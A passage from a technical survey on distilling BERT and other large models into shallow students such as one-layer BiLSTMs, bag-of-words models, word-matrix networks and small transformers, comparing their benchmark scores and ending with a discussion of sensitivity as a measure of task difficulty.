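Part of the MNLI deficit has little to do with depth, because the student is a siamese encoder, which reads the premise and the hypothesis separately. With 150 units per direction, it has to compress the premise into 300 numbers without access to the hypothesis. A speaker's remark that the Cardinals were "mostly a losing team" might be paired with a hypothesis about the team's record, the speaker's home town or the decade, and the same vector has to work for all of them. BERT reads both sentences together, so it can use the hypothesis to pick out the relevant parts of the premise.

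A deep model that also encodes the two sentences separately gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by doing so. *Towards Non-task-specific Distillation of BERT via Sentence Representation Approximation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists scores for one such system, DSE, which uses the 24-layer BERT. DSE scored 80.9 on matched MNLI, against 86.7 for BERT-large reading the sentences together. This suggests that 5.8 of the 13.7 points between the distilled BiLSTM and its teacher come from encoding the sentences separately, and 7.9 from everything else. The split is rough because DSE's score also reflects how its designers trained it. DSE is not an upper limit for siamese models, since the BiLSTM scored 88.1 on QQP and DSE scored 86.9.

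A single recurrent layer doesn't need a siamese design. A BiLSTM could read the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, or an attention step could link them. Tang and colleagues leave pairwise word interaction and attention for future work. Liu, one of the colleagues, later distilled several tasks at once into an LSTM with attention in a thesis, *Towards Effective Utilization of Pretrained Language Models*. Liu reports results comparable to those of methods designed for transformer students, but this student is no longer a plain recurrent layer.

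### Changing only the sentences

In the first experiment, the distilled student had BERT's logits to copy and many more sentences than the control. Tang, Lu and Lin (2019) separated these two differences in a follow-up, *Natural Language Generation for Effective Knowledge Distillation*. They changed only the transfer set, keeping the BERT-large teacher, the one-layer BiLSTM and the squared-error loss.

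They argued that because the teacher supplies the labels, the transfer set should supply sentences like those in the task, which random edits to the training sentences do only indirectly. So they fine-tuned a pretrained language model for one pass over the task's training sentences, then sampled new sentences from it one word at a time until it produced an end-of-sentence marker. For paired tasks, the model generated both sentences as one text with a separator between them. They used two generators, the 345-million-weight version of GPT-2 and a Transformer-XL trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they built one set with the earlier rules, leaving out the fragment rule because it had lowered accuracy in preliminary tests, and another from IMDb film reviews. Each set had 800,000 sentences.

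They tested four GLUE tasks: SST-2, CoLA, STS-B and MRPC. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and in MRPC, it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases. The STS-B score is the correlation with human ratings, times 100. CoLA is scored by MCC, and SST-2 and MRPC by accuracy.

| What the BiLSTM learned from | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 87.6 | 9.5 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
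| BERT's logits, no transfer set | 88.4 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| BERT's logits, film reviews | 92.0 | 18.8 | – | – |
| BERT's logits, rule-made sentences | 90.7 | 27.5 | 81.1 | 76.1 |
| BERT's logits, Transformer-XL sentences | 91.9 | 36.5 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| BERT's logits, GPT-2 sentences | 92.7 | 40.0 | 82.1 | 80.2 |
| BERT-large (the teacher) | 94.9 | 60.5 | 86.5 | 85.4 |

Without a transfer set, training the student to copy BERT gave almost no benefit. Its SST-2 score rose by 0.8 points, but its CoLA score fell from 9.5 to 0.0, the score for a model that labels every sentence acceptable. Most of the benefit came from training the student on more sentences labelled with BERT's predictions.

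The CoLA column is the clearest evidence that earlier failures were partly due to the training data. All its students have the same one-layer design, and all but the first had the same teacher and loss. The student trained with GPT-2 sentences scored 40.0, so the design can reach that score, but CoLA's 8,500 training examples were too few for the student to find weights that good. The generated set is about 94 times that size. From the second row alone, a reader might reasonably have concluded that a one-layer BiLSTM cannot judge grammar, and the result with rule-made sentences would have suggested a limit of about 27.5. The GPT-2 sentences closed 60% of the gap on CoLA and 70% on SST-2, compared with 35% and 42% for the rule-made ones.

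The type of sentence mattered as well as the number. Film reviews worked well for SST-2, whose sentences are film reviews, and poorly for CoLA. BERT judged about eight review sentences acceptable for each one it judged unacceptable, so the student saw few examples of bad grammar. The ratio was 2.4 in CoLA's own training set and 2.7 in the GPT-2 sentences for CoLA. The GPT-2 text was also more varied than the rule-made text. In the SST-2 sets, 77% of its three-word sequences were unique, against 44% in the rule-made text. The sentences did not have to be good, and one GPT-2 example reads "cansfield 's further oeuvre encompasses it somehow , and the surreal feels natural".

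However, this success does not separate the effect of depth from that of pretraining. GPT-2 had been trained on a large collection of web pages, so the new sentences it generated for the student reflected some of what it had learned about English. BERT's labels conveyed more of this knowledge, so the BiLSTM benefited indirectly from pretraining. The result still shows that a shallow network can reach these scores, because the finished student has one recurrent layer and runs without BERT or GPT-2, but it reached them only with the help of those two deep networks.

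The student scores 40.0 on CoLA, 20.5 points below BERT-large, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Tang, Lu and Lin did not try a larger transfer set or a much wider student, so their results don't show whether one recurrent layer could score much higher.

A small later experiment fits the same pattern. In *Distilling BERT for low complexity network training*, Mangalwedhekar (2021) distilled BERT-base into a 64-unit BiLSTM with no pretrained word vectors and no transfer set. SST-2 accuracy rose from 83.0 to 84.4, closing 13% of the gap to BERT-base. A version with an attention layer on top started higher, at 85.2, and gained only 0.2 points from distillation. Mangalwedhekar suggests that such small models had become saturated, but the follow-up's 0.8-point gain without a transfer set suggests that a lack of new sentences could explain the result just as well.

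### Real unlabelled text

If a shallow student mainly lacks data, the obvious remedy is real text from the same source. Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah (2019), in *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data*, used such text for four classification tasks: the topics of news stories (AG News), the categories of Wikipedia articles (DBpedia), and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and of Amazon electronics reviews (Elec). Their student has one BiLSTM layer with 600 units in each direction. It takes each unit's largest value over all positions instead of using the last hidden states. This helps with long texts such as IMDB reviews, which average 235 words. The model has 13 million weights, about 9 million of them in word vectors.

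The student also learned from more than BERT's logits. In the first stage, it learned to reproduce the vector that BERT's last layer computes for each text. In the second, it learned from BERT's logits and the true labels together, starting with the top layer and gradually unfreezing the lower ones.

| Task | Student, labels only | Student of BERT-base | BERT-base | Student of BERT-large | BERT-large |
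|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.7 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| IMDB | 89.4 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| Elec | 90.6 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| DBpedia | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

The student distilled from BERT-base scored within half a point of its teacher on every task, so one recurrent layer can classify topics and review sentiment about as accurately as BERT-base. These tasks are fairly easy for shallow networks, though. Even without a teacher, the student came within 3 points of BERT-base on all four. The teacher was also weaker on AG News than it could have been, because Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah fine-tuned it on only 7,600 of the 120,000 training examples. They stripped the labels from the other 112,400 to use as unlabelled news stories.

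Replacing BERT-base with BERT-large as the teacher raised the student's score by 2 points on AG News, by half a point on IMDB and not at all on the other two tasks. Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah take the widening gap between student and teacher as a sign that the student had become saturated. Saturation would mean the student had reached the limit of its capacity, which is plausible for a network 26 times smaller than its teacher. But the amount of unlabelled text stayed the same when the teacher improved, so the data could also have limited the student.

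Distillation helped most when labels were scarce. With 500 labelled reviews per class, the student scored 61.5% on IMDB without distillation and 89.1% with it, the same as BERT-large. On Elec, distillation raised its score from 65.7% to 91.0%, slightly above BERT-large's 90.4%. Without a teacher, the student reached 89.4% on IMDB when trained on 12,500 labels per class, so its low score with 500 was almost entirely due to too little labelled data. Distillation made up for the missing labels by training the student on BERT's labels for unlabelled reviews.

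Most of the teacher's contribution was labelling text. When Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah gave the student only BERT-large's chosen label for each text, without its logits and internal vectors, accuracy fell by just 0.1 to 1.2 points. They found that BERT's probabilities on these tasks were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so its logits added little information beyond the labels.

### Copying BERT before choosing a task

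Apart from Liu's LSTM with attention, the students so far learned one task each, so even the best of them match BERT in only a narrow sense. Wu and colleagues tried to pass on something more general. Their student, a one-layer BiLSTM with 512 units per direction, read sentences from Wikipedia and learned to reproduce the vector that BERT-base computes for each sentence before any fine-tuning. The loss is

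½ (1 − cos(t, s))

where t is the teacher's vector, s is the student's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. After 4 million sentences the loss on new Wikipedia text was 0.024, which means an average cosine of about 0.95. They then fine-tuned the student on each GLUE task, much as one fine-tunes BERT.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI matched | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, no teacher | 84.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
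| BiLSTM that first copied BERT's sentence vectors | 90.0 | 86.2 | 72.6 | 75.1 |
| The same, plus task distillation with rule-made sentences | 91.1 | 88.6 | 73.0 | 76.2 |

This general training improved the student's results on every task and reduced the number of labels it needed afterwards. With a fifth of the SST-2 training set, the student scored 85.9% on validation data, while the plain BiLSTM scored 84.5% with the full set. BERT-large scored 91.9% with the same fifth, so the student had gained only part of BERT's advantage.

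More Wikipedia text added little. Going from 1 million sentences to 4 million raised SST-2 validation accuracy from 88.9% to 89.4% and MNLI from 72.0% to 72.5%. Changing the training procedure also made little difference on MNLI. Copying logits on rule-made sentences gave 73.0%, copying sentence vectors gave 72.6%, and doing both gave 73.0%. Because these results are within half a point of each other, the training procedure is less likely to be what limits accuracy, and the siamese design, the student's size and its single layer are more likely, though none of these experiments varies those three separately.

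### Tagging words, where the student can beat its teacher

In a tagging task, the model labels every word. Given the command "play wow by jon theodore", it should mark "wow" as a track and "jon theodore" as an artist. This suits a BiLSTM, which has a hidden state for each word and need not compress the sentence into one vector. *Distillation of encoder-decoder transformers for sequence labelling* (2023) used T5-base, with 220 million weights, as the teacher and a BiLSTM with about 1 million as the student. (A second, smaller BiLSTM reads the letters of each word, so this student is slightly deeper than the others.)

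T5 writes its answer as text, so it does not directly give a probability for each tag. The researchers therefore went through the sentence word by word and had T5 score every possible tag as the continuation of its answer so far. This gives a set of scores for each word, which the student can learn to match as it would a classifier's logits.

When only 100 training sentences were labelled, the distilled student beat its teacher, T5, on all seven datasets. On ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, the F1 scores were 79.9 for the plain BiLSTM, 85.0 for T5 and 86.8 for the distilled BiLSTM. On mTOP, a harder set of commands to a digital assistant, they were 43.1, 51.9 and 54.8. The student learned from the 100 true examples and from T5's labels on the rest of the training set, so it trained on thousands of sentences, while T5 was fine-tuned on 100. The student's lead shrank when the researchers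 used 300 labelled sentences. They interpret this as evidence that distillation partly acts as a regulariser, which agrees with the finding of Mason-Williams and colleagues about uninformative teachers.

With 500 extra sentences, training the student on T5's scores for the tags as well as the tags themselves raised its F1 on every dataset, for example from 83.8 to 85.1 on ATIS. With full training sets and no teacher, the BiLSTM was within 0.4 to 3.5 points of T5 on every dataset, so the gap a shallow network has to close on these tasks is small.

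### Students of large language models

Teacher models are much better now than BERT was, so a natural next experiment is to distil a current large language model into a single recurrent layer. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 each differ from it in an important way.

- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks*, distilled into bidirectional GRUs and found recurrent students better than transformers at small sizes. But their recurrent students had two to six layers, the teachers were encoders of 126 and 150 million weights, and the texts were computer programs. They ruled out large language models as too expensive to run for the purpose.
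- *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) trains a BiLSTM student to find the first wrong step in a language model's reasoning. The BiLSTM reads the large model's hidden states, so the deep model still does the work of understanding the text.
- *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) uses large language models as teachers and recurrent students, but the students are full-scale language models that take tests in mathematics and coding.

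Researchers who want a classifier that needs little compute now usually choose a small pretrained transformer as the student. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) distils Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, into ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. The student's F1 was 0.028 lower than the teacher's on one dataset and 0.007 lower on the other, but it handled about 90 texts a second, compared with the teacher's 2. In *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026), a language model rated the sentiment of 10,889 literary sentences, and six BERTs of different sizes learned from the ratings. The error rose with each step down in size, from BERT-large to BERT-tiny. The smaller BERTs have fewer weights as well as fewer layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate depth either.

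It is therefore unknown whether a one-layer BiLSTM would learn more from a 2026 model than it did from BERT-large. Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah saw small gains when they switched to a larger teacher, which is a reason to expect little improvement on sentiment. On CoLA, the student gained 12.5 points from better sentences alone, and a modern language model could at least write a far better transfer set than GPT-2 did.

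## Distilling into bags of words, word matrices and deeper students

Tang and colleagues showed that distillation can transfer part of BERT's accuracy to a single-layer BiLSTM. Other researchers kept BERT as the teacher but used students that were simpler than a BiLSTM, or that had attention layers like BERT's but fewer of them. Comparing these students helps separate the effect of depth from the effects of size, architecture and pretraining.

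### A student that ignores word order

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Low-Resource BERT Distillation* (2020), Wasserblat, Pereg and Izsak distilled BERT-base into two small networks. The first is a bag-of-words model with about 80,000 weights, which stores a 16-number vector for each of 5,000 words. It averages the vectors and passes the result to a small classifier. The second has two stacked BiLSTM layers and 685,000 weights, about 500,000 of them in word vectors. Both students learned only from BERT's logits.

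The experiment simulates a shortage of labels, so the teacher was trained on at most 1,000 labelled examples per task. The students were trained to reproduce its outputs on 20,000 to 50,000 unlabelled texts from the same dataset. SST-2 and CoLA have too few sentences for this, so the researchers made a million sentences for these tasks by swapping words in existing ones. The scores are F1, except for CoLA, which uses MCC.

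| Task | Labels for the teacher | BERT-base | Bag of words | Two-layer BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 400 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Emotion (emotions in tweets) | 1,000 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,000 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 200 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 1,000 | 56 | 10 | 10 |

On the first three tasks, the bag of words came within a point of its teacher, which is 1,375 times larger. A network that treats "I loved the comedy" and "comedy the loved I" as identical can therefore reach these scores. But these scores are low for BERT. On AG News, the teacher scored 87.3 with 400 labels, whereas Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah's BERT-base scored 92.1 with 7,600.

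Wasserblat and colleagues checked how much the weak teacher mattered by repeating the SST-2 experiment with 6,920 labels.

| Model on SST-2 | 200 labels | 6,920 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (the teacher) | 83.5 | 91.0 |
| BiLSTM, distilled | 80.7 | 86.1 |
| Bag of words, distilled | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| BiLSTM, labels only | 63.1 | 78.8 |
| Bag of words, labels only | 62.8 | 81.2 |

With more labels, the gap to BERT grew from 4.4 points to 9.0 for the bag of words and from 2.8 to 4.9 for the BiLSTM. BERT, the teacher, improved by 7.5 points and the bag of words by only 2.9. With 6,920 labels, distillation improved the bag of words by only 0.8 points, which suggests that a bag of words this small is near its limit on SST-2. Distillation improved the BiLSTM by 7.3 points. Without a teacher, the BiLSTM had scored below the bag of words, so comparing the two networks trained on labels alone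 would have wrongly suggested that the bag of words was more capable.

On CoLA both students scored 10. Wasserblat and colleagues attribute this to the students' architectures, which they consider poorly suited to detecting grammatical structure. That is plausible for the bag of words, but it can't be the whole explanation for the BiLSTM, because a one-layer BiLSTM had already scored 40.0 in 2019. That student had a larger teacher, trained on all 8,500 labelled examples, and it learned to match the teacher's outputs on sentences generated by GPT-2. The score of 10 therefore reflects this training set-up and this small network more than a general weakness of BiLSTMs.

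### Words as matrices

A bag of words loses word order because a sum is the same in any order. A product of matrices usually is not. Suppose the word "dogs" has the matrix A and "chase" has the matrix B, where a semicolon starts a new row:

A = [1 1; 0 1]  B = [1 0; 1 1]

To get each entry of a product, one multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second and adds up the results. The top-left entry of AB is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, while the top-left entry of BA is 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. In full:

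"dogs chase": AB = [2 1; 1 1]
"chase dogs": BA = [1 1; 1 2]

A classifier that reads the top-left entry can tell the two phrases apart. Adding the matrices gives [2 1; 1 2] in either order.

Galke, Cuber and colleagues (2021), in *General Cross-Architecture Distillation of Pretrained Language Models into Matrix Embeddings*, used this idea to build a student for BERT. Each word has a 20×20 matrix, and the student multiplies these matrices to represent a sentence. It also multiplies a second set of word matrices from the last word to the first, and sums the words' ordinary 400-number vectors. The resulting 1,200 numbers go to a small feed-forward classifier.

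The product is a kind of recurrent layer, whose hidden state is the product so far and which multiplies that state by the next word's matrix. It can compute things that a sum cannot, such as whether the number of negations is odd or even. Suppose "not" has the matrix [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the two columns, and every other word has the identity matrix, which changes nothing. A second "not" then undoes the first, so the columns end up swapped only if the number of negations is odd. This is the parity task, on which Lizaire and colleagues found that networks with nonlinearity only between layers needed at least four layers. Matrix products also suit parallel hardware, which can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so finish a 32-word sentence in five rounds instead of 31 steps.

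The student is shallow but not especially small. It has 37 million weights, about a third as many as BERT-base. Nearly all of them are in a table that stores 1,200 numbers for each of BERT's roughly 30,500 word pieces.

Galke and colleagues compared two ways of using BERT as the teacher. In general distillation, the student reads Wikipedia and books, predicts hidden words and learns to match BERT's predictions for them. It then learns each task from labels, without BERT. In task-specific distillation, the student copies a BERT that has been fine-tuned for the task, starting from random weights or from those learned in general distillation. The scores below are for GLUE's validation data.

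| Model | Average of nine GLUE tasks | CoLA | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matrices, general distillation | 66.6 | 16.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 | 66.6 |
| Word matrices, task-specific, random start | 63.2 | 13.0 | 83.3 | 86.1 | 63.3 |
| Word matrices, both kinds | 64.6 | 23.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.8 |
| ELMo | 68.7 | 44.1 | 91.5 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| BERT-base (the teacher) | 78.9 | 57.9 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 84.2 |

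The best average for word matrices, 66.6, is 12.3 points below BERT-base. The gap is small on QQP (2.5 points) and large on MNLI and CoLA. A different variant has the best CoLA score, 23.3, but a lower average.

Galke and colleagues report that they doubled the CoLA score of earlier work that distilled BERT into a different architecture. They compare their result with the 10 that Wasserblat and colleagues obtained, but leave out the one-layer BiLSTM that had scored 40.0 two years earlier, 16.7 points above the best word-matrix score.

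Galke and colleagues did not test how the scores change with the size of the matrices, so 23.3 may not be the highest score word matrices can reach. Adding extra sentences made by the word-swapping method raised the score on SST-2 but not on CoLA. Several networks with a BiLSTM on top of the word embeddings scored exactly 0 on CoLA. A BiLSTM can score 40.0, so those zeros must be failures of training.

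### Reading sentence pairs together or apart

BERT encodes the premise and the hypothesis together, whereas the distilled BiLSTM of 2019 encoded them separately, which probably explains part of its lower score on MNLI. Galke and colleagues tested both methods on the same word-matrix student, trained from random weights with BERT as the teacher. In the separate version, the classifier receives the two sentence vectors and their absolute difference. The BiLSTM's classifier also receives their elementwise product.

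Reading the sentences separately worked much better than reading them jointly, raising the average over GLUE's seven sentence-pair tasks from 55.8 to 66.8. MNLI rose from 50.0 to 62.5 and QQP from 78.6 to 86.6. STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, rose from 18.5 to 58.6 and accounts for just over half of the average gain.

This happens because a product of matrices merges the two sentences into one result, from which the classifier can't easily recover either. BERT benefits from reading both sentences together because attention keeps every word's vector available for comparison. So giving a one-layer BiLSTM both sentences as a single sequence might not help it on MNLI either, although, unlike a plain product, it has gates that can help keep the sentences apart.

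### Transformers with few layers

A student built from attention layers can read sentence pairs jointly, as BERT does, and researchers can pretrain it on ordinary text. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, pretrained 24 small BERTs with 2 to 12 layers and 4.4 to 110 million weights. Google's *BERT Miniatures* lists GLUE test scores for four of them, which learned the tasks from labels without a teacher. Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *TinyBERT*, trained a four-layer network in the same way and then trained an identical one to copy BERT-base.

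| Model | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Teacher | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4 | none | 0.0 | 83.2 | 70.2 |
| BERT-Mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3 | none | 0.0 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 512 | 29.1 | none | 27.8 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| BERT-Medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7 | none | 38.0 | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| Four-layer BERT | 4 | 312 | 14.5 | none | 19.5 | 87.6 | 75.4 |
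| TinyBERT, four layers | 4 | 312 | 14.5 | BERT-base | 44.1 | 92.6 | 82.5 |
| TinyBERT, six layers | 6 | 768 | 67.0 | BERT-base | 51.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 109 | none | 52.8 | 93.4 | 83.9 |

Both width and depth helped. BERT-Small has the same depth as BERT-Mini and twice the width, and it scored 27.8 on CoLA, compared with 0.0 for BERT-Mini. BERT-Medium has the same width as BERT-Small and twice the depth. It scored 10.2 points higher on CoLA and 2.4 higher on MNLI, but no higher on SST-2. Each step also adds weights, so neither comparison isolates the effect of width or depth.

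Small pretrained transformers do not always beat a one-layer BiLSTM trained by distillation. A BiLSTM distilled using sentences generated by GPT-2 scored 92.7 on SST-2 and 40.0 on CoLA, beating the eight-layer BERT-Medium on both. On MNLI, however, BERT-Medium scored 7 points above the distilled BiLSTM, and even the two-layer BERT-Tiny beat the BiLSTM trained only on labels (70.2 against 68.7).

Turc and colleagues also compared students of similar size but different depth on SST-2, and found that depth helped more than width only after pretraining. Among pretrained students, one with 6 layers and 35.4 million weights did far better than one with 2 layers and 39.2 million. Among students that started from random weights, accuracy followed the number of weights, whether they learned from labels or from a teacher.

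The benefit of pretraining came mostly from the layers, not from the word vectors. When Turc and colleagues pretrained only the word vectors and then distilled, the students got less than 24% of the improvement on MNLI that full pretraining gave, and BERT-Tiny got only 5%. This matters for the BiLSTM students, most of which had only their word vectors pretrained. Building a student from the bottom layers of a pretrained 12-layer network was also a poor substitute for full pretraining, and a two-layer student made this way lost more than 73% of the gain.

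A student can do without pretraining if it has enough unlabelled text of the right kind. On Amazon book reviews, students trained from random weights to copy BERT-large's predictions on 8 million reviews did 3% better on average than students that were pretrained and then fine-tuned on labels. On MNLI, the pretrained students did 12% better on average. Suitable sentence pairs for this task are hard to find, and the 1.3 million that Turc and colleagues collected came partly from other tasks. Students that had both pretraining and a teacher did best on every task.

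### Copying every layer

TinyBERT's training was more elaborate than that of any shallow student. Its four layers learn to reproduce the attention scores and output vectors of BERT's layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, respectively. Because TinyBERT's vectors have 312 numbers and BERT's have 768, a learned matrix converts one into the other before the comparison. TinyBERT also learns to copy BERT's word embeddings and, in the last stage of training, its logits.

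The student does this twice, first copying an ordinary BERT-base on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and then copying a fine-tuned BERT-base on an enlarged version of each task's training set. Jiao and colleagues enlarged each set by making 20 versions of every example, in which each word had a 0.4 probability of being replaced by one of 15 candidates. The candidates were words to which BERT assigned a high probability in that position or, if the original word was rarer, the words with the most similar word vectors.

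With this training, the four-layer student closed 74% of its gap to BERT-base on CoLA, 86% on SST-2 and 84% on MNLI. Jiao and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Every row below shows validation scores for the same network.

| Training of the four-layer student | CoLA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.8 | 82.8 |
| No copying on Wikipedia | 40.8 | 82.5 |
| No copying on the task | 28.5 | 80.6 |
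| No enlarged training set | 29.8 | 80.5 |
| Copies BERT's top four layers | 35.9 | 81.7 |
| Copies BERT's bottom four layers | 38.5 | 80.6 |
| Copies only word embeddings and logits | 11.2 | 71.7 |

The same network scored from 11.2 to 50.8 on CoLA, depending only on how it was trained. Changing which teacher layers it copied moved the score by up to 15 points.

The last row is a useful comparison for the shallow students. In that version, the Wikipedia stage trains only the word embeddings, so the attention layers start the task untrained and learn mainly from the teacher's logits. The 2019 BiLSTM learned in much the same way, starting with pretrained word vectors and an untrained recurrent layer and learning to copy its teacher's logits. It scored 73.0 on MNLI, and the four-layer transformer scored 71.7, although the transformer has more layers and reads both sentences together. The experiments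 used different test data and teachers, so the small difference in scores means little. But the transformer gained 11 points when it also copied BERT's layers, so a score in the low 70s can come from the training method alone. The BiLSTM's score is therefore weak evidence that one recurrent layer is too shallow for the task.

The results also agree with Gupta and Karmalkar's analysis, in which a student failed to learn a task by copying only final outputs but could learn it layer by layer. TinyBERT's smallest version has four layers, so these experiments do not show how well the method would work for a student with one or two.

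Depth beyond four layers made little difference at a fixed size. In Jiao and colleagues' comparison, a MobileBERT with 24 thin layers and 15.1 million weights averaged 77.0 on GLUE, the same as a four-layer TinyBERT with 14.5 million. MobileBERT did slightly better on CoLA (46.7 against 44.1) and slightly worse on MNLI (81.5 against 82.5). The comparison is not clean, since MobileBERT had a larger teacher and did not copy it on the individual tasks. With half of BERT-base's layers, a six-layer TinyBERT with 67 million weights nearly matched its GLUE average (79.4 against 79.5).

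### Newer students

The bag of words has returned in recent years as a way to compress sentence encoders, which are transformers trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Model2Vec, an open-source library released in 2024, runs each word in the vocabulary separately through such an encoder, shortens the resulting vectors and gives common words less weight. It represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors, so the transformer no longer has to run. These vectors are static, which means a word has the same vector in every sentence, and the average still ignores word order. The encoder's layers influence the word vectors, but the student can't reproduce what those layers do when they combine words. Turc and colleagues got a small share of their gain from word vectors alone, which is a reason to expect little from this method on tasks like MNLI.

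Large language models have replaced BERT as teachers, but their students for classification are usually deep. The student in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* is a full ModernBERT, with 22 layers and 149 million weights. It is unclear how much it gained from its teacher, Llama-3.2-3B. On the first of two sets of patents, the distilled ModernBERT scored 0.845, slightly less than the 0.852 it scored when trained on labels alone. On the second, it scored 0.851 with distillation and 0.806 with labels alone, but the teacher's score on that set ranged from 0.785 to 0.858 across training runs.

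The same study gives a reason to doubt that a larger teacher would help a shallow student on easy tasks. Its researchers fine-tuned language models with 1 to 7 billion weights on all 120,000 training examples of AG News, and the best labelled 92.9% of the test stories correctly. Mukherjee and Hassan Awadallah's one-layer BiLSTM, taught by BERT-large, had reached 94.3% in 2019. The language models might have scored higher if training had adjusted more than a small set of added weights, but they seem unlikely to teach a recurrent layer much about news topics that it cannot learn from BERT.

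Recurrent students have meanwhile become much deeper. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) starts from language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and replaces the attention block in every layer. The new block combines two parts:

- a recurrent memory with input, forget and output gates, like those of an LSTM, which summarises the whole text so far in a state of fixed size
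- an attention step that covers only the latest 512 tokens and the first four

The output gate controls how much of each part is used. The student keeps the teacher's word embeddings, feed-forward networks and all its layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Training first makes each new block reproduce the output of the attention block it replaced. It then adjusts the whole network to predict the next token and to match the teacher's probabilities for the teacher's 256 most likely tokens.

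The Llama student matched its teacher on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and language understanding, and a student of Olmo3-7B nearly matched its own. The students were weaker on some reasoning tests and at finding a single detail in a very long text. The long-text result fits the theorem about position lookup, since a state of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited text. These students are recurrent but not shallow, so their success is evidence that a deep model can work without full attention, but it leaves open whether the model needs its depth.

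## Which language tasks defeat shallow models, and why

Shallow models distilled from BERT come close to it at recognising a text's topic or sentiment, but fall well short on grammar (CoLA) and inference (MNLI). Wasserblat and colleagues suggest that topic and sentiment depend mostly on which words occur, so BERT's ability to read words in context helps little there, while CoLA depends on how the words fit together. A measure from the theory of Boolean functions makes this idea testable.

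### Majority vote and parity

Suppose an input is a string of three votes, each 1 or −1. Majority vote returns the more common value. Parity returns 1 if the number of −1s is even, and −1 if it is odd. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of votes for which flipping that vote alone changes the result.

| Votes | Majority | Sensitivity of majority | Parity | Sensitivity of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
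| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 1, −1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

Over all eight possible inputs, majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5, while parity always has the maximum of 3.

The simplest text classifier gives each word a score, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold t. It can compute majority by using the votes as scores and setting t to 0. No choice of scores works for parity. Suppose the third vote is 1, and let S(a, b) be the total score when the first two votes are a and b. Parity requires S(1, 1) and S(−1, −1) to exceed t and S(1, −1) and S(−1, 1) not to, so S(1, 1) + S(−1, −1) must be larger than S(1, −1) + S(−1, 1). But both sums add up the same word scores, so they are equal.

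A hidden layer after the sum can compute parity, like repeated negation, with a zigzag function, but the zigzag has to be steep. When a classifier reads the average of n word vectors, changing one word moves the average by only about 1/n, so a classifier that reacts to every word needs a slope that grows with n. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) use this to show that a model that averages vectors for windows of k neighbouring words has a sensitivity of at most 2L²C²k², where C limits the length of the vectors and L limits the slope of the classifier. With L and C both equal to 1, the limit is 2 for single words and 8 for pairs of words, however long the text is.

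No such bound applies to an LSTM, which can compute parity. Hahn and colleagues found that training nonetheless favours functions of low sensitivity. They trained LSTMs with 128 units to fit functions of 7, 10 or 15 bits and tested them on the same inputs, so the networks did not need to generalise. The LSTMs learned the low-sensitivity functions perfectly. After 100,000 training steps, they were not much better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones.

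### The sensitivity of real tasks

Most random changes to a sentence produce nonsense, so Hahn and colleagues used a language model, XLNet, to propose plausible replacements. They let a replacement cover several words because some changes of meaning require a new phrase. For each part of a sentence, they sampled ten replacements, used a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a more heavily trained version of BERT) to score the resulting sentences from −1 to 1, and took the variance of the scores.

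In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", XLNet replaces "gorgeous" with words such as "charming" and "stylish". All ten versions stay positive, so the variance of the label is 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" range from "bleak" to "beautiful", and the variance is 0.58. Block sensitivity is the largest total variance across all ways of dividing the sentence into separate parts. It is 0.93 for the first sentence and 1.88 for the second, which has three parts that can each flip the label.

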